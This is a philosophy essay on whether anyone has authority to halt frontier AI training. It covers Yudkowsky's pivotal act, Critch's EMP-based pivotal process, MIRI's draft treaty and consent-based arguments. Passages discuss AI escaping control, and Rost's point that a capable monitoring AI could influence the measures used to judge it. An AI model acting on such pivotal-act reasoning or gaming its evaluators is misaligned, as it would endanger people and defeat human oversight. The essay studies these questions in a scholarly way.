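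McBride treats this as a clarification, though he allows that one could naturally read it as a concession. It looks like a large one. Raz's earlier drug regulator example and his argument that a person makes fewer mistakes by deferring to a better judge both relied on superior knowledge. If the halting actor's only advantage is that it recognizes dangerous runs, then a director who believes its warnings already knows what she needs to know. The actor is an excellent adviser to her, but nobody has shown that it has authority over her.

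The halting actor could still claim authority to coordinate developers and to choose an exact limit. But in the safe run, nobody else's behavior depends on the developer's, and she has excellent grounds for thinking that her run falls within any sensible limit. Raz's second reply therefore gives her even less reason to obey than his first did.

Star and Delmas think Raz didn't need to concede so much. They imagine a teacher who knows exactly what is best for her adult student, who is justified in believing that she does. They think the student ought to follow her instructions, even if nobody may blame him when he doesn't. They also suggest that an alarm clock could have authority if it reliably helps people do what they have reason to do. This makes Raz's theory consistent but much less useful for defending a halt. Someone who sleeps through an alarm doesn't wrong the clock, and if a halting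 actor has authority only in that sense, a director who disobeys doesn't wrong the halting actor either.

Darwall's objection is weaker against a halt than against the financial adviser. He allows that the normal justification thesis can look plausible when a person's reasons already involve accountability to other people. Darwall's pension is mainly his own concern, but everyone a dangerous run might kill can demand that the director stop it. The halting actor can make the same demand as a member of the moral community, though its scientists and inspectors give it no more standing than the laboratory's neighbors have.

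To forbid the *safe* run, an authority would need the power to create a new duty. Raz told Darwall that he had been trying to explain this power, whereas Darwall was mainly interested in demands that people perform duties they already have. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because Raz had defined his own problem as including "the normative standing of demands" for obedience. The fact that someone would do well to obey doesn't explain why anyone else may demand it, and Raz's 2010 reply doesn't explain this either. The people in danger could provide that standing by choosing someone to make demands on their behalf, which is another reason to take Hershovitz's argument about procedures seriously.

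### Who should decide about a halt

The independence condition applies to whole matters, such as whom to marry or whether medicines are safe, so Raz's theory requires someone to judge whether training very large models is a matter people should decide for themselves.

An individual developer shouldn't have the right to decide for herself if her models may be dangerous. Choosing one's own friends is valuable even for people who choose badly, partly because they bear most of the consequences. The director might make the same argument for testing an experimental drug on herself, but not for a run that might kill her neighbors, who also have lives of their own to direct. The halt interferes with her career, but it closes one line of work and leaves her free to choose among the rest, as a ban on private nuclear reactors does for physicists. Acting rightly matters more here than deciding for oneself.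 If the director has no duty to stop the safe run, the reason is that the order doesn't improve her decision, not that the matter is personal.

The question of whether a people should decide is harder, because a halt involves more than one decision. A vote should not settle whether a particular model will escape control, just as it should not settle whether a bridge will stand. But engineers who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much of it to accept.

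Suppose a ten-year halt would lower the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent, but would delay a cure that would have saved 30 million people. One percent of 8 billion is 80 million, so the halt saves more lives on average. Someone dying of the disease might still prefer to accept the higher risk, and someone who thinks mainly about future generations might support a halt that saved far fewer people now alive. Skill in testing models doesn't show which of them is right. Hershovitz's point about the shortage of moral experts applies here, so the people affected should decide together how much risk to accept, who bears the burden and when the halt ends.

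Extinction would affect everyone, so a single country is too small a group to make this decision alone. If its citizens voted after a fair debate to keep training dangerous models, the vote would not give them a right to endanger foreigners, just as a family's vote would not give it a right to set off fireworks beside a neighbor's thatched roof. A national vote to stop other countries' laboratories has a similar but less serious defect, because it restricts outsiders without asking them but doesn't put them at risk of being killed by a model.

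If a lethal run might start before a worldwide decision could be made, the halting actor shouldn't wait for a vote before it cuts the power. But a bystander who takes charge at an accident is expected to step aside when the ambulance crew arrives, and the other helpers would have good reason to stop following her if she sent the ambulance away. Similarly, a halting actor that had years to consult the people it was protecting, and chose not to, could no longer defend its claim to obedience by saying there had been no time.

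## 2022 to 2026: The dispute over stopping AI

The faster dangerous AI spreads, the less time anyone trying to halt it would have to consult people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, expected it to spread very quickly. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of thinking) will kill everyone.

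Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving. He argued that if the big laboratories all held back, smaller ones would catch up later, and that building only weak, harmless AI would not help because it could not stop a rival. He concluded that whoever first gets a powerful AI under control must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a lethal one. His example was to "burn all GPUs," meaning the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he did not advocate this and had picked it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would take.

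A pivotal act doesn't require anyone to obey. If somebody melts the laboratory director's chips, she can't train her model, whatever she thinks her duties are. So Yudkowsky needs only a permission to stop her, not a duty on her part to obey, but the permission has to be very broad. Burning every GPU would destroy the property of hospitals and video game players who endanger no one. He also wrote that he would settle for an AI that performed such a task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This was the minimum he would accept, and he thought the alternative was near-certain extinction. But at a 49 percent chance, the expected death toll is at least 490 million, and none of those people would have agreed to the gamble.

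### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued the same month that nobody should even plan a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he predicted that a laboratory known to want to burn everyone's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to carry out pivotal acts of their own. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal the AI on a thumb drive to serve their own idea of the greater good.

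Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough. He wanted many institutions to bring about the change together, through what he called a pivotal process. For example, a system might make the whole internet much more secure and include a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that could shut down any computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. Imposing this system on the world would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone, whereas it would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of the system. Critch thought trying the second approach would be safer, but he did not predict that people would manage it.

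Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the emitters, and what violence they would use on countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening any such measure would be. Under Critch's proposal, a country that refused would still not have consented, however many institutions took part. The proposal does have advantages over a single act, because each state could install emitters under its own laws and no one institution's mistake would be as dangerous.

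### Who would have agreed

Later proposals depend on more people's agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the conditions for lifting the ban are a broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures in 2025, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reported over 133,000.

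The ban could begin without anyone's agreement but couldn't end without the public's. It would continue even if scientists agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe, as long as the public still didn't want it. The Statement therefore covers something close to the safe run, and the danger of extinction can't justify the ban in that case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which fits the scientific condition but not the public one. To defend the public condition, signatories have to argue either that people have a right to decide whether superintelligence should exist, or that it would harm them in other ways, such as by putting them out of work.

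MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty to put such a ban into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The United States and China would be the founding members of an Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

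The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. If they are right, no director has the excellent grounds that the safe run requires. Their draft treats any unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which would be false in the director's case. It also allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the technical body's head judges safe. A director who could have applied for an exemption but trained in secret would have a weaker complaint than one who had nowhere to apply.

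In a shorter version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that the Council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities." They expect other states to join as they come to understand the danger, encouraged by incentives such as access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, by economic sanctions. If a state or rogue actor tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. These measures make it more likely that the coalition would have the effective power Raz required. But by consent theorists' standards, a state that signs only to escape sanctions hasn't freely agreed, and its signature wouldn't show that its developers had agreed either.

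The drafters hope Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, will declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Consent theorists could count such a declaration as an agreement if Taiwan were really free not to make it.

The treaty would also restrict much more than the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run at the limit could produce a model that would once have needed nine times as much computing. So the draft bans research that would make AI more capable or efficient, forbids states to assist such research by teaching or publishing it, and suggests that inspectors interview researchers and keep track of their jobs. A real halting actor would therefore have to tell people what they may study, while an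 imagined one might claim authority only over model size. It is much less obvious that acting rightly matters more than deciding for oneself when the decision is what to study.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. If so, the treaty may well be the lesser danger. In Simmons's terms, that would help justify the treaty, but it wouldn't show that the Council has a right to rule anyone.

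Opponents of AI development could also go to court. If a California judge ruled, under existing state law, that companies there had to stop work on the most advanced models, the judge would claim no authority beyond what the state's courts already claim. Consent theorists might find this the easiest kind of halt to defend, because a company that chooses to do business in California has done more to accept its laws than someone who was born there. But the order would not bind foreign competitors, so it could not end a race with them.

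These ways of stopping AI therefore differ in whose agreement they need, though none needs the director's. Someone could carry out a pivotal act without anyone else's agreement. The MIRI treaty needs the agreement of governments, a court order would need a judge to apply laws that Californians already live under, and the Statement gives the public a say over when a ban ends.

### The symmetry argument

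Developers who object that they never agreed to a halt invite an obvious reply, which is that nobody agreed to their work either. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains in the press release that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK." *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the Statement, adds that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. The argument has five steps:

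1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Developers of the most advanced AI expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Hardly anyone has consented to it.
4. So developers wrong nearly everyone.
5. So they can't object that a halt lacks their consent.

People who think the danger is imaginary will reject step 2, but some developers can't easily do so. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Step 3 is hard to deny, because people who accept a chatbot's terms of service agree to the company's rules, not to a risk of extinction that they would face whether or not they subscribed.

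Consent theorists can accept everything up to step 4, since they already think people have a natural duty not to endanger one another. The mistake in step 5 is confusing consent to a risk with consent to be ruled. A man who fires a gun in his garden can't complain if his neighbor takes it away without permission, but he can complain if the neighbor then gives him orders about the rest of his life. So the argument supports a permission to stop dangerous runs and restates a duty developers owe to the people in danger, but it doesn't give the halting actor a right to be obeyed.

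A defender of the argument could reply that developers already rule everyone else, because they decide how much danger other people must live with. That may be true, and it would make their complaint about being ruled hypocritical, but it would not by itself give anyone else a right to rule them.

Requiring consent would lead to deadlock if everyone had to agree to everything, because a single refusal could prevent either a halt or AI development. But consent theorists hold that people need others' consent only to endanger or command them, not to leave them alone. It follows that nobody may train a dangerous model without the consent of those at risk, and nobody may order a developer to give up a harmless one without the developer's consent.

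Step 2 is false of the safe run because that run is harmless. Defenders could reply that the director still gambled with other people's lives, since those people couldn't know her run was safe. But she had excellent grounds for believing it was, and a driver who has checked her brakes doesn't gamble with pedestrians' lives just because they haven't seen the brakes. The argument therefore applies only to runs whose developers lack such grounds, which may include every real run at the frontier.

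The consent argument also counts against some ways of enforcing a halt. An actor that risks a war to destroy a computing cluster endangers people who never consented, just as AI developers do. So does anyone who attempts a pivotal act that might kill a billion people.

### Why a poll is not consent

Supporters of a ban can point to opinion polls. The Future of Life Institute released a US poll with the Statement, and Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

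Consent is an act that changes what other people may do to you or what you owe them. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should wait has stated an opinion, but she hasn't authorized anyone to act on it. People who weren't polled haven't even stated an opinion. The 64 percent figure also doesn't show who respondents think should make developers wait, or by what means. A respondent might want stricter product safety laws but be horrified if a foreign power seized American data centers.

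Even if every answer counted as consent, the 64 percent couldn't consent for the rest, who may include the director. Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population, also couldn't consent for everyone else. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in its press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He apparently counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported the unregulated status quo, so his figure could include people who had no opinion.

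The polls show that AI developers don't have everyone's consent, since many respondents objected, but they can't show that an actor who halts development has everyone's consent. They may still help governments predict how a referendum would turn out. A referendum held after a proper debate would have a much better claim than a poll to count as a public decision. Wolff and Simmons would deny that it bound a developer who voted no, but someone who thinks fair procedures create authority could disagree.

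### The right people to use power

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has asked who may exercise power through AI. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps that warned people who had been near an infected person worked properly only with a system that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but couldn't supplement the work of human contact tracers. Lazar thinks that even if they balanced privacy and health correctly, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies.

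Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power over other people threatens their liberty, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together, even when the powerful mean well. To answer these objections, the right people must use power in the right way, as well as for good ends. A good enough end can override the objections if no less objectionable means would achieve it, but something regrettable remains. Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to exercise power, and he assumes that a right to govern must come from democratic authorization, which resembles consent but is collective.

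Lazar could therefore accept that a company was right to halt its competitors' dangerous training runs and still deny that it had any authority to do so. He also holds the unusual view that when someone without authority makes a justified decision, the person it affects often has no valid complaint, but everyone else does, because they have a right to determine who holds power over them. A director whose training run was lethal could hardly object to the company stopping it, but the public could object that nobody had put either the company or the director in charge.

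The powerful must also be able to show that they have authority. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to choose 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. One of them tells you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. She can't prove that anyone appointed her, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey. An inspector enforcing a halt under a secret agreement would be in the same position.

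Lazar's account works better within a country than across the world. He holds that authority depends on authorization by a political community, and no community that includes every developer has a way to vote. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would not by itself meet his standard for everyone else.

Whoever imposes a halt might try to make up for this with good procedures, such as published rules and an appeals board. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses a similar attempt by Meta, whose Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove posts. Abiri thinks such a board can improve how a company uses its power without justifying the company's having that power. He is interested in whether people *recognize* power as rightful. Such recognition is authority only in Wolff's descriptive sense, though it would make developers more likely to comply without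 force.

### If the halting actor relies on an AI

Yudkowsky thought that a pivotal act would require an AI able to do things its makers could not have worked out. Whoever halts AI development might also use an AI to decide which training runs are dangerous. Rost's April 2026 paper considers a similar case, in which an AI far more capable than any human institution has a limited and revocable role, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with a treaty. He argues that even if the AI tries to do its job faithfully, it fails four of six tests that people apply to institutions such as central banks. Better design might fix two of the failures, by enforcing limits on the AI's role and by not depending on a single system. The other two concern whether people can understand its reasons and effectively contest its decisions, and he thinks solving these would take new political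 theory.

Rost finds Raz's theory the most promising defense of such an AI, because people can benefit from an authority without following its reasoning. But they need to be able to judge its record. If the AI forbids 200 runs over ten years and nobody dies, the record looks the same whether it prevented several catastrophes or none of the runs was dangerous. Human regulators have this problem too, but outside experts can reexamine their decisions. Rost adds that a sufficiently capable AI could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. The director then couldn't know that it judged better than she did, as Raz requires. Neither could the officials passing on its orders, who would be deferring to the AI as they expected her to defer to them.

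It matters why people can't follow the AI. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that people couldn't understand even with full access to it. He argues that an AI restricted to reasons people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth consulting. That conclusion seems hasty, because checking an argument is often far easier than finding it. Wolff's mathematician, for example, learns from a proof she could never have discovered. If the AI could give the director evidence of that kind, she could check it and decide for herself. But she would then be taking advice, and the AI would not need any authority over her.

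Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, so an AI that people can't understand was likely to fail them. He answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which shows that they aren't rigged, though not that they are the right tests. His point about track records holds even for someone who cares only about results. It also supports crude rules like MIRI's limit on computing. A fixed limit forbids more safe training runs than a brilliant AI would, but people can understand it and check whether a laboratory has obeyed it.

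### What the philosophers' arguments imply

Wolff, Simmons, Estlund and Raz wrote mainly about individuals and their governments, so applying their arguments to a state that rejects a halt takes an extra step. Locke thought independent governments relate to one another as individuals do where there is no government. On that analogy, a state may refuse to sign a treaty, but its refusal gives it no right to endanger people abroad.

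A halt would require less of ordinary users than of developers. MIRI's draft would let users keep using existing models, so their main loss would be the better models developers might have built. The table is therefore about a hypothetical user whom the halting actor has told not to run a model trained in breach of the halt. The answers apply the four philosophers' arguments and are not quotations.

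| | A developer who receives the halt order | A state that rejects the halt | A user told not to run a forbidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wolff** | Study the evidence and decide for yourself. You may have good reasons to stop, but the order isn't one of them. | Other states can't bind you by outvoting you. You have no right to command your own citizens either. | Learn enough of the science to form an opinion, and act on that. |
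| **Simmons** | You owe the halting actor no obedience unless you freely agreed to it. You must not endanger people, and anyone may stop you if you do. | A treaty you didn't freely sign doesn't bind you. Others may still stop dangerous runs on your territory. | You have agreed neither to the risk nor to the halt. You must not harm anyone with the model. |
| **Estlund** | You have a duty to obey if it would be wrong to reject a halt on these terms. The halting actor's expertise isn't enough. | You may refuse if the terms are unfair, but not just because you want to win the race. | The halting actor owes you a justification that no reasonable person could reject, even if you know little about AI. |
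| **Raz** | Obey if doing so helps you act on the reasons you already have, and you can find out that it does. You need not obey if you can clearly tell that your run is safe and nobody else's conduct depends on yours. | Keep to the limit if that helps you do what you already have reason to do, such as ending a race that you can't end alone. | Follow the ban as you would follow rules on medicines, unless you can judge such models as well as the regulator can. |
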